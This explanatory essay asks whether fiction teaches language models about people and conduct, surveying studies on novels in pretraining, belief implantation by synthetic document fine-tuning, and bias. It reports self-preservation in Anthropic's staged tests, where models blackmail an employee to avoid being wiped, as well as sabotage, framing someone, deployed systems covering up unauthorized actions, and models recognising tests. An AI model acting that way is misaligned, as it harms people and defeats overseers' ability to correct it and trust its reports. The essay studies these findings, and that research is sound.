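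Currie and colleagues point out that a novel may be the best source on some subjects, such as what the novel says and how its author writes. Word prediction rewards this kind of learning. A model trained on enough romance novels can tell what a clenched jaw means in a romance novel, but it has learned what one means in a real hospital corridor only if the meanings are similar.

### Which of Currie's premises are about readers

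Several of Currie's premises are about human psychology: readers check less when little is at stake, a difficult style may distract them, and they may only be pretending to learn. These premises don't describe a language model, which learns by adjusting its weights after each prediction.

Other premises are that novelists have no proven expertise in subtle mental processes, that they gain most from inventing motives, and that hardly anyone checks their work for truth. These premises don't depend on who reads the book, so they also apply to models.

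Currie's objection to treating long novels as thought experiments is partly about human readers' limited attention and partly about the charm of the characters, which is a feature of the text. If novelists tend to give the opinions they favor to likable characters, a model can learn to associate being likable with being right without having to like the characters itself.

Even if a premise about human readers doesn't apply to a language model, the model isn't necessarily a better learner. A model that does no checking during training could end up with the same false beliefs as a careless reader.

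### Two models, one of them trained on novels

Roland and So trained two versions of BERT to find out what difference novels make to a model. Unlike most current models, BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained one version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 2 billion words that included 500 million from self-published novels on the website Smashwords.

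They tested both versions on passages that neither had seen.

| Test passages | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% of hidden words correct | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

The average loss on novels fell from 2.38 to 1.66. This improvement is larger than it looks, because the typical probability the model gave to the correct word roughly doubled, from about 9 to 19 percent. The second version did slightly worse on Wikipedia, which is unsurprising since it had trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text.

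In Wikipedia articles, the second version still did consistently better on about two dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "herself", "know", "want", "eyes", "say", "asks", "could", "would", "something" and "nothing". Most are words for talking to people, or for describing what people want and what might happen. Novels did not help with names. "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which the second version did worst by comparison. Roland and So conclude that fiction taught the model more about how texts keep referring to a person after introducing them.

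A few words on the list, such as "scorer" and the euro sign, are harder to connect with novels. Roland and So describe only one model of each kind, so some of the differences could come from chance variation between training runs.

They also had each version generate fifty sentences. The Wikipedia version produced lines such as "parliamentary elections were held in british india". About half of the other version's sentences contained dialogue, such as "our man died. he was accounted for", and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions.

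For their last test, they looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had most improved prediction, and kept the top passage from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages involved more than one character. In one, from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, Mia tells Sean from her hospital bed to go home and rest. He clenches his jaw, and she takes this as a sign that he wants to argue. In many of the other passages, a character also infers another's intentions from a face or gesture.

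The material the model learned from therefore contains something like theory of mind, but this doesn't show that the model learned it correctly. Nearly all fifty passages came from turning points, such as a fight, a confession or a first meeting. Tetreault needs Sean's jaw to reveal his feelings because the scene has to bring the couple together, whereas a real hospital visitor may clench his jaw because he has toothache. The passages were those where fiction helped most, so they make the novels seem more dramatic than they are overall. Still, they fit Currie's suspicion that novelists shape behavior to suit the story.

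BERT dates from 2018 and is far smaller than today's models, which train on far more text. The novels were mostly commercial fiction, not the books that Nussbaum recommends. Roland and So measured how well the models predicted words and what sort of sentences the models produced. Roland and So did not test whether novels improved a model's moral judgment or conduct.

### Training texts labeled as untrue

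A human reader usually knows that a novel is fiction, but Currie argues that this does little to protect her from its errors. Researchers have tested whether a fiction label protects language models. They use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on machine-written texts that resemble ordinary documents, such as news reports, textbook passages and forum threads. All the documents in a set support the same false claim.

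Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to plant 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one claim at a time, usually with 40,000 documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They say a model believes a claim to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, one related task was to make a web page with a recipe.

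The method often worked, so Slocum and colleagues tried adding warnings. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened belief only in blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible claims, even though the models easily identified the documents as false when asked whether to trust them.

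Harry Mayne and colleagues (2026) call this effect "negation neglect". *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes one of their main examples, a set of about 10,000 documents reporting that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Emphatic notices before and after each document said that none of it had happened, but models trained on the documents still came to treat the victory as real.

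Penman ran similar tests on Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than Llama 70B, and also tried a new remedy called Goggles. The table shows the share of the model's answers that treated the invented material as untrue.

| Invented material | Documents without a label | Documents labeled as untrue | Documents without a label, trained with Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22% | 22% | 94% |
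| A dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other people and things | 7% | 12% | 94% |

With labeled documents, the model identified the material as fictional only about 9 percent of the time. The label made almost no difference, since the first column shows that the model did about as well without it. The 30 percent figure for the dentist is very imprecise, so the size of the apparent drop there is uncertain. Penman puts the overall success rate with Goggles at about 91 percent, slightly above the average of the last column.

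Goggles is a separate program that adjusts the weight changes during a model's training without changing the documents. To prepare Goggles, Penman gave the model documents with a statement that they were fictional and recorded how it answered questions about them. Goggles then learned to adjust the weight changes so that a model trained on the documents without that statement would give similar answers. It also worked on documents that were not used to prepare it.

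So a model can learn that, in a made-up story, Sheeran won a race, but ordinary training on labeled documents doesn't usually teach it this. Penman suggests that this may be partly because the label is so short compared with the document, but did not test the idea. Goggles has been tried only in fine-tuning one small model, and it may not work for pretraining on whole libraries of novels.

Slocum and colleagues found another way to stop the false claims from taking hold. They began each training conversation by telling the model that the claims were false and that it should pretend they were true. When they later removed this instruction, the model no longer held the claims. The same approach worked less completely with ordinary documents. They suggest, though this is untested, that the pretending directed the changes into whatever part of the model handles role-play rather than the part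 that answers truthfully.

These experiments support Currie's conclusion that a label is poor protection, though his explanation of people's credulity doesn't apply to models. Without special measures, a model mostly learns to continue documents as written, and a document about Sheeran's training schedule continues as if he had really won.

However, none of the documents were novels. Readers can usually recognize a romance from its first page, but a news report still reads like news even with a notice that it is untrue. The experiments also tested explicit claims about dates, temperatures and people, not what models learn from fiction about jealousy or shame.

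### Why models still know that Hogwarts is fictional

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that a model pretrained on novels does not treat wizards as real, as one might expect it to if labels usually fail. They tested Qwen3-8B, the same model Penman used, so a difference between models does not explain the contrast.

They matched each of 24 famous fictional people, places and things, including Hogwarts and Darth Vader, with something real, such as Eton College. For each item, they measured how probable the model made the answer "real" compared with "fictional". The average probability of "real" was 0.994 for the real items and 0.002 for the fictional ones. They use the difference, 0.992, to measure how well the model separates the two, with 1 being a perfect score.

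The model also did well with names the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. It scored 0.938 on these, probably because an unfamiliar name is a sign that something may not exist. Unfamiliarity can't explain its success with Hogwarts, which is a familiar name.

Sutradhar and Roger then tested models they had fine-tuned on documents about a single false claim. These models still scored 0.925 on famous fiction, but only 0.620 on made-up names. The average probability that a made-up thing was real had risen from 0.008 to 0.343, even though the fine-tuning documents were about something else. Fine-tuning evidently affected the models' knowledge of famous fiction much less than their general caution about unfamiliar names.

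One possible explanation is that models learn about Hogwarts from many texts besides the novels. Reviews, interviews and encyclopedia articles mention that J. K. Rowling invented it, and the school does not appear in exam league tables or local news. To predict all these texts well, a model has to distinguish Hogwarts from Eton. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, every document describes the false claim as true, and the label is the only evidence against it. Style may also help, since the difference between the two BERT models' sentences shows that even a small model can learn to write differently in fiction and in an encyclopedia. Nobody has tested directly whether either factor explains the contrast.

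Another result from Sutradhar and Roger fits the idea that a model needs contrasting examples. They tried to get a model to accept a false claim only when it appeared in a special tag in the model's instructions. When they trained the model on tagged documents alone, it often accepted false claims even without the tag. They largely fixed this by adding ordinary questions, with no tag or an irrelevant one, paired with the original model's normal answers. The contrast apparently taught the model what the tag meant.

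Models might also respond better to a familiar kind of label. On the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan reported that naming a known fiction author as the source of a false claim reduced a model's belief in it much more than a flat denial did. But the test used only one claim, and gabeorosan later agreed that differences in wording largely explained the effect.

A better experiment would use a newly written novel that no existing text mentions. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the novel alone and another on the novel plus reviews that discuss it as fiction, then ask both copies about the novel's characters and places. If only the second copy identified them as invented, the difference would come from the reviews. A third copy, trained on the same story rewritten as news reports, would show how much the style matters.

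Even if a language model could perfectly distinguish fictional schools like Hogwarts from real ones like Eton, that would answer only part of Currie's objection. The model would also have to distinguish an author's true ideas about people from the false ones, and reviews rarely settle which are true.

### Thousands of novelists instead of one

Currie's objection to relying on novelists remains a problem for models, but a model doesn't have to rely on any one novelist. Suppose that, in real life, one estranged brother in ten turns up at the other's deathbed. Some novelists will write this reunion too often and others too rarely. Across a thousand novels these mistakes may roughly cancel out, and a model trained on all the novels could be more accurate about how often such reunions happen than most of the novelists.

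Training on many novels cancels out their errors only if novelists make different mistakes. They may share some, because what makes a good story isn't always what usually happens. A reconciliation, for example, usually makes a better ending than continued estrangement. If estranged brothers reconcile in six out of ten novels but less often in life, a model trained on a thousand novels will learn the wrong rate more firmly than a model trained on one. Shared errors are most likely on questions of motive, which is where defenders of fiction most want accuracy.

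Nonfiction could correct such errors, since a model's training texts also include memoirs, court reports and psychology papers. Whether it does may depend on how the model weighs conflicting sources. Slocum and colleagues varied whether the people and institutions in their false documents were famous, invented or absent, and the models learned the claims equally well in each case. Consistency and directness mattered much more. A careful study of estranged families might therefore have little influence against thousands of novels, however distinguished its authors. But the documents in these experiments all agreed with one another, and Slocum and colleagues cite work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) suggesting that models can learn to favor the more trustworthy-looking source when training texts conflict.

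Correction may also take the form of learning what is typical of each kind of text. A model can learn, for example, that brothers reconcile six times in ten in novels and one time in ten in social workers' reports, and predict each accordingly. It would then have both an accurate and an inaccurate picture of how often brothers reconcile, without confusing them. But if a user asked whether to expect a visit from his own brother, the model might rely on the inaccurate picture, because his question might resemble a scene from a novel as much as a case report.

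So a large and varied collection of texts gives a model some protection that the reader of a single novel lacks. How much this helps on questions of motive and character is unknown, and the protection would be weakest on subjects that other kinds of writing barely cover.

### Training a model with and without the books

Currie's demand for evidence is much easier to meet with models than with people. Researchers can make two copies of a model, train only one on novels, and give both the same tests. They can't raise two identical children and keep novels from one of them. Researchers also choose what each copy is trained on, which removes the problem of self-selection that arises when people choose their own reading.

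de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment of this kind in Norway. The government wanted evidence about how to compensate authors whose books developers use. The researchers first trained a model with 7 billion weights on Norwegian and other texts, leaving out books and newspapers whose copyright publishers controlled. They then gave copies of it further training on different collections, including one of 117,319 fiction books and another of 359,979 nonfiction books.

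They tested the models on 28 tasks in areas such as reading comprehension, common sense, world knowledge, translation and avoiding popular misconceptions. Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve performance, but adding fiction seemed to make it worse. Currie says researchers who study human readers have hardly looked for this kind of result.

This result is not evidence that novels corrupt a model's understanding of people. Most of the tasks measured knowledge or language skills, for which an encyclopedia is more useful than a love story. The fiction collection was also less than half the size of the nonfiction one, and both copies of the model were trained for the same number of further steps, so the fiction copy presumably went through its texts more often. That repetition may have been less useful than new text.

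A fairer test of what novels teach about people would train one copy of a model on a large set of novels and another on the same number of words of memoir and journalism, as Posner might suggest. Both would then predict how real people had behaved in situations neither had been trained on, such as whether a couple in counseling stayed together. Researchers would need to train several copies each way, because two training runs can differ by chance. They should also measure the models' confidence to see whether Currie is right that fiction encourages unearned certainty about other minds.

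Such experiments take a lot of computing. The extra training on fiction in Norway took about 7,500 hours of processor time, and the whole project, with 17 models, took 270,000. That is still far more practical than following human readers for thirty years. If the copy trained on novels predicted people's behavior better, Currie would have the evidence he asks for, but only about models. Human readers might still learn less from the same books, or learn something different.

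## Whether stories change how models act, and whether the other doubts apply

Currie asks whether fiction gives an accurate picture of people, but a model could have an accurate picture and still behave badly. Posner, Keen and Bloom are concerned with behavior. Language models act in the ordinary sense, because developers connect them to other programs. If a model that manages an email account writes a command to send a message, the email program sends it.

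Anthropic has tried to improve the behavior of its Claude models by training them on stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments.

### Tests that tempt a model

The researchers measured behavior mainly with staged dilemma tests, which put a model in an invented situation where it could gain by acting badly. In one, the model handles a company's email and is instructed to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is about to wipe the model, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can comply, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

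In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes chose blackmail in tests like this. One model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead, reasoning that it could not serve American interests once the company had wiped it. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Each test measures the share of attempts in which the model acts badly.

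### Did the models learn this from science fiction?

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's fine-tuning might have accidentally rewarded bad behavior, or the behavior might have carried over from training meant to make the models more capable. They favor the third, that the fine-tuning did not cover situations of this kind, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. Most of the safety examples Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were ordinary chats in which the model did not operate other software.

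On this account, the model treats the emails about Kyle as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned how AIs behave from science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly.

Part of their evidence is that, in the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scene had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, although the rate was still quite high for Claude. This fits the idea that fine-tuning had shaped a character called Claude, while other names called up more general expectations about AIs. The result does not show that those expectations came from science fiction. News reports and research papers also describe dangerous AIs, and Anthropic did not train a copy of the model without science fiction to see whether it behaved better.

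### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic added new stories instead. The researchers showed a pretrained model the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and act. They followed it with a note that the next text was a story about a superintelligent AI that embodied these principles, and the model wrote the story.

They then trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such stories, roughly as much text as a hundred novels. Afterwards they fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on the conversations. The model trained on stories misbehaved significantly less often in the staged tests, even though the stories had not been written with blackmail or the other test situations in mind.

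In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories to a collection of training documents about the constitution. The stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, and many were only about a difficult conversation with a user. The AI in them sets boundaries, handles its own self-criticism and stays calm, while the narrator describes its thoughts. Compared with training on the documents alone, adding the stories reduced blackmail and other bad behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A rate of 30 percent, for example, would fall to between 10 and 23 percent.

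The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent after training on a large collection of constitutional documents with an emphasis on positive stories, but we can't tell from this how much the stories contributed. The experiment with 12,000 stories is better evidence, though the copies trained on stories also received about 30 million more tokens of training. Any additional text about good AIs might have produced some of the benefit, since the blackmail rate kept falling as Anthropic enlarged its collection of documents.

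It is also unclear what the stories need to contain. Kutasov and colleagues think the portrayal of psychological health matters, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

### Showing the action and giving the reasons

Stories were only one of the methods Anthropic tried. The obvious alternative was to show the model examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenes much like the tests. About 10,000 of these examples lowered the average rate of bad behavior across the three tests only from 22 to 15 percent.

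They then produced new examples in which the AI talked more about its values. They gave the model writing the responses an extra instruction, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed it before training. In one example from the first set, an AI that inspects fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system, but most of its answer is about its goals and the rival's failings. In one from the second set, an AI refuses to falsify performance data, explains that it opposes deception, and plans to object openly to the unfair standard its employers are judging it by.

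The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Scenes in which an AI resists temptation | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenes with more discussion of values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of those scenes | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

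Every example in the second and third rows shows an AI behaving well. The large difference between the two rows suggests that it helps to show why the AI acts as it does. This resembles Nussbaum's claim that readers of *The Golden Bowl* benefit from following Maggie's deliberation, not just from learning what she does.

But the most efficient training used advice conversations, in which the person asking has the dilemma, rather than fiction about an AI. In one, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to act more often without human approval. The model discusses the risks but declines to choose a threshold, saying that the people responsible for the grid should decide. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of bad behavior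 was 19 percent, hardly lower than with no extra training.

Another drawback of training on scenes close to the tests was that it did not improve results on a separate, broader assessment of the model's behavior. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenes, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from those scenes, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

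### Good and bad AIs in pretraining

Anthropic's experiments changed a model that had already finished pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch on different texts in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

One version of the model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out texts about AI and unfavorable mentions of other intelligent nonhuman beings. This removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text, including material on characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more versions were trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AIs that behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total and included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages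 and film plots.

The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it share their developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The extra documents covered situations from some of the questions but not from a second set, which the researchers based on a textbook.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, situations from the textbook |
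|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing texts about AI reduced bad choices, which supports the idea that models pick up bad behavior from what people write about AIs. The result is only indirect evidence about science fiction, because the filter also removed news and technical research. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

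A model that picked at random would choose badly half the time, so the first and third versions were not far from guessing on the situations the documents covered. The result for the good examples is much more convincing, since 9 percent is far from chance. Bad examples had a larger effect when the researchers added them only at the very end of pretraining, raising bad choices to 74 percent.

After all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning, the researchers told them to be helpful, honest and harmless and tested them again. The model pretrained with good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model given bad examples throughout pretraining now also did better than the ordinary one, at 21 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad behavior if it learned about that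 behavior early. When the bad examples came only at the end of pretraining, the rate after fine-tuning was still about 43 percent.

### How far the improvement carries

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports tests of some of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three further in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

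On questions like those Tice and colleagues used, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On a more varied set of chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the models had to carry out tasks, such as programming problems they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not clearly differ.

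OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make AI misbehavior more salient to a model, which would explain why the bad examples sometimes helped. If so, the moral of the documents mattered less than their topic. In the blackmail test, one of the exceptions, the copy trained on good examples behaved better than the copy trained on bad ones. This agrees with Anthropic's result, but it also suggests that a researcher who relied on the blackmail test could overestimate how widely the training works.

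The two companies' findings do not flatly contradict each other. Anthropic used different texts, many of them about its constitution, and its later training rewarded harmless behavior. In a small Claude model, the advantage from constitutional documents and carefully chosen conversations lasted through that training. OpenAI left out safety training to see what the documents did by themselves.

Anthropic's optimism about this kind of training is also limited. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training, which aims to make models act as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found in May that the effects of some methods carried over well to unfamiliar tests. Both can be right, because training on stories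 can improve a model's behavior in a blackmail test but not in a long programming job.

### Huckleberry Finn with an AI companion

None of these results shows that *Middlemarch* or *The Golden Bowl* makes a model behave better. The stories that improved behavior were machine-written and about AI characters, and the researchers tested how models behaved when acting as an AI. A novel about a widow or an unhappy marriage gives a model no example of what an AI should do.

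The closest thing to an experiment with literature is in an appendix to Tice and colleagues' work. They had public-domain fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI. In their example, Huckleberry Finn acquires a "happy and steadfast AI companion". The 5,219 rewritten texts averaged nearly 170,000 tokens, so many were as long as a novel. The researchers also tried about 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being whose name was an artificial label.

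Both kinds of story did much worse than the documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The stories with the labeled being helped somewhat when the researchers told the model it was that being, but they still did worse than the documents about AIs.

Tice and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Long stories spend most of their words on scenery, plot and other characters. A friendly companion on a raft also rarely has to decide whether to deceive its developers, and a small model may not be able to apply what it learns from one kind of situation to the other. The more successful documents also resembled the test questions, which gave them an advantage unrelated to fiction.

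This result counts against the hope that a model will absorb goodness from a good character in a long book. It is weaker evidence against novels themselves, because the books were rewritten and the researchers measured only how the models would act as AIs. The Norwegian study and Roland and So's experiment used unaltered novels, but they measured language skills and prediction, not conduct.

Researchers could test directly whether stories change how a model acts by training one copy on ordinary novels and another on nonfiction, then comparing how the copies treat people in practical tasks. For instance, a model that arranges work schedules might learn that an employee is grieving a death. It could give her a lighter week, or it could use her distraction to get her to accept the worst shifts.

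### Does Keen's gap appear in models?

Keen's explanation of the gap between feeling and helping does not describe a language model, because it depends on a person who feels something for a character and must then decide whether to act.

In the blackmail test, a model predicts words just as it does when it continues a story about an AI, except that some of the words may be commands for an email program. Training that makes "the AI accepted the decision" a more likely continuation can therefore change what the model does without a separate step to motivate it. Anthropic's stories changed the model's behavior even though they were clearly fictional, which fits the finding that labeling false claims as fiction does little to stop models from learning them.

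So stories probably affect a model's actions more directly than a reader's. But the staged tests are also fictional, as is Kyle, the blackmail target. A model that behaves well in them may have learned only that the AI in this sort of scene turns out to be good. Keen asked for documented cases of help to real people, and these tests do not provide any.

The experiment with names provides some evidence for this worry. If an AI's name affects whether it sabotages research, good behavior may depend on which character the model is continuing. In another sign of this, Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The Harry Potter study had a slightly similar result, since the passages helped only children who identified with Harry.

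Training may also teach models to recognize tests instead of to behave better. OpenAI raises this possibility about its own experiment. The Claude models in Anthropic's experiments had finished pretraining before the company published its blackmail test, so they could not have read about the test in their pretraining data. But a model might recognize that a set of emails is unlikely to be real if it contains both a threat to the model and an affair the model could use for blackmail.

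Evidence from real use is less reassuring. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. Good results in staged tests are therefore not enough to establish good conduct elsewhere, though the methods may still have helped, since the models might have behaved worse without them.

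Keen's account of why readers fail to act therefore does not apply to models, but her demand for evidence does. A reader may feel for a character and still not act on the feeling, whereas a model may behave well in one kind of text but not in a different task, perhaps under another name.

### Who decides what the stories teach

Posner objected that the literary canon contains too much cruelty and too many conflicting values to improve anyone. Anthropic avoided this problem by using 12,000 new stories written to fit a chosen set of principles, instead of choosing from existing books as a teacher must.

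The same method confirms Posner's other point, that the values come from whoever selects the books. Anthropic wrote its constitution first, then had a model write stories to match. Another developer could use the same method to teach obedience to a government, or indifference to everyone except paying customers. Tice and colleagues' good and bad documents came in the same forms, including science fiction and film plots, but pushed the models in opposite directions.

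Posner also thought readers can take a book's cruelty calmly, without adopting its values. For models, the evidence is mixed. Bad examples did lasting harm when they came at the end of pretraining, but left a model easier to improve when they were spread throughout it. Science fiction about murderous computers might therefore harm a model that gets no further training and help one that does. The experiments are too few, and the models too small, to justify adding or removing such stories.

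The results give some support to his suspicion that the message matters more than the fiction. The advice conversations needed only 3 million tokens, and Tice and colleagues' short, direct documents did better than long stories. But Anthropic got a further improvement when it added stories to documents about the constitution. The stories may have contributed something the documents lacked, such as a character's reasoning in the middle of a conversation.

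If that reasoning is what helps, stories written for training differ in an important way from the novels Nussbaum admires, because a narrator who explains why the AI is right leaves little room for rival interpretations. Posner could list half a dozen views of Maggie Verver because Henry James never settles the matter. A story that taught a model as clearly as Anthropic wants might strike a critic as preachy. The success of such stories doesn't show how well more ambiguous books would work.

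Posner's claim that understanding people is morally neutral applies fully to models. To blackmail Kyle, a model has to work out that he wants to hide his affair and would do a lot to protect his marriage. Novels are full of such situations and could help a model predict how a frightened husband will react. After training on the advice conversations, a model in the same test still recognized that the emails could destroy Kyle's marriage, but it rejected blackmail because that would violate his privacy and manipulate him through threats. The training changed what the model did with its understanding of Kyle, and nothing suggests that it improved or worsened that understanding.

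### Whose lives count for more

Bloom's objection that empathy is biased can apply to a model even if it feels nothing, because it can learn partiality from its training texts. If those texts describe one group's troubles in detail and mention another's only as a number, the model's predictions can reproduce the difference.

Some evidence suggests that models learn partiality from text. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) reports that Chinese language models produced more positive text about "we" than about "they". Models that had only been pretrained produced particularly negative text about out-groups, and fine-tuning them to follow instructions partly reduced the difference. Since the bias existed before that fine-tuning, it probably came from the pretraining text.

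Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, tested something closer to Bloom's concern. They told a model that it was, for instance, a white person, and gave it a short account of someone's experience, such as feeling sad after a series of job rejections. They then asked the model to estimate how strong the feeling was. They used 6,050 accounts that real people had written, and varied both the identity of the person in the account and the identity they gave the model.

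Models generally predicted stronger feelings when the two belonged to the same group. The pattern was clearest in Llama 3.1 8B, where it appeared for race, nationality and religion. In the much larger 70B version, it was weak for race and nationality, and there was no clear gap for religion. Larger models may therefore be less partial, but two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend.

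The result could also arise because a model told to answer as a white person is predicting, perhaps correctly, that white people underestimate Black people's sadness, which it could do without having that bias itself. But if a company gave a customer service model a national identity, customers from other countries could be worse off in either case.

Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran the largest experiment on whether models favor one identified victim over many, collecting nearly 52,000 responses from 16 models. The models acted as evaluators for a charity, read an appeal, and decided how much of an imaginary $5 to give. On average, they favored the identified victim by 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley found for single victims in studies of people.

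If the later reanalysis is right and people barely have this bias, the models have learned an exaggerated version of it. That could happen because charity appeals and news reports often focus on one child. A model trained on them would learn how such appeals are written, which may not match how people respond to them.

Individual models varied very widely around the average. Some models fine-tuned to follow instructions favored the identified victim by as much as 1.56 standard deviations, while some models designed for reasoning favored the group described by statistics by up to 0.85. The text that models learn from therefore explains only part of the result, and later training matters a great deal.

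Raiyan's results on reasoning are awkward for Bloom, who wants reasoning to correct our sympathies. Asking the models to think step by step raised the bias from 0.15 to 0.41. Only telling them to reason as utilitarians, by weighing overall welfare, reliably removed it. A model that reasons without such a principle may produce better arguments for helping the child in the story. Bloom could fairly reply that he recommends reasoning with impartial principles, which is the kind that worked.

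Raiyan also found that the number of victims made no difference to how much the models gave. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, reports that most models did respond to numbers in written dilemmas where saving some people means sacrificing others. One model's probability of acting was about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, and 0.6 when one would die to save ten. When the dilemmas were presented as pictures, many models became much less sensitive to the numbers. Written captions with similar detail did not have this effect, so the pictures themselves seem to have caused it.

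Emotional details and family ties can also sway models more than people. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), when a story adds such details to a case that is already clear, models often change their answers while people often don't. For instance, the story might make someone a relative when professional duty still settles what to do. A skilled storyteller might therefore influence models more easily than people, at least in cases like these.

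Some partiality in models differs from the pattern Bloom describes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. OpenAI, which made the model, is an American company, so this ranking does not seem to reflect a preference for people nearby. Such rankings may also be unstable, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences among countries changed with the setting in which the models were used.

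These studies show that models can be partial, but not how much fiction contributes. The training text mixes novels with news, charity appeals and online arguments, and none of the studies compared models trained with and without novels. Anthropic's staged tests did not measure partiality either. An AI that learned from stories to be patient and kind to the user in front of it might treat people outside the conversation no better than before.

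Developers can at least use a procedure like the orchestra screen that Bloom praised. A charity using a model to rank requests for help could remove names, nationalities and photographs before the model sees them. The charity would still have to decide which personal details to keep, because a child's age or illness may be what makes one request more urgent than another.
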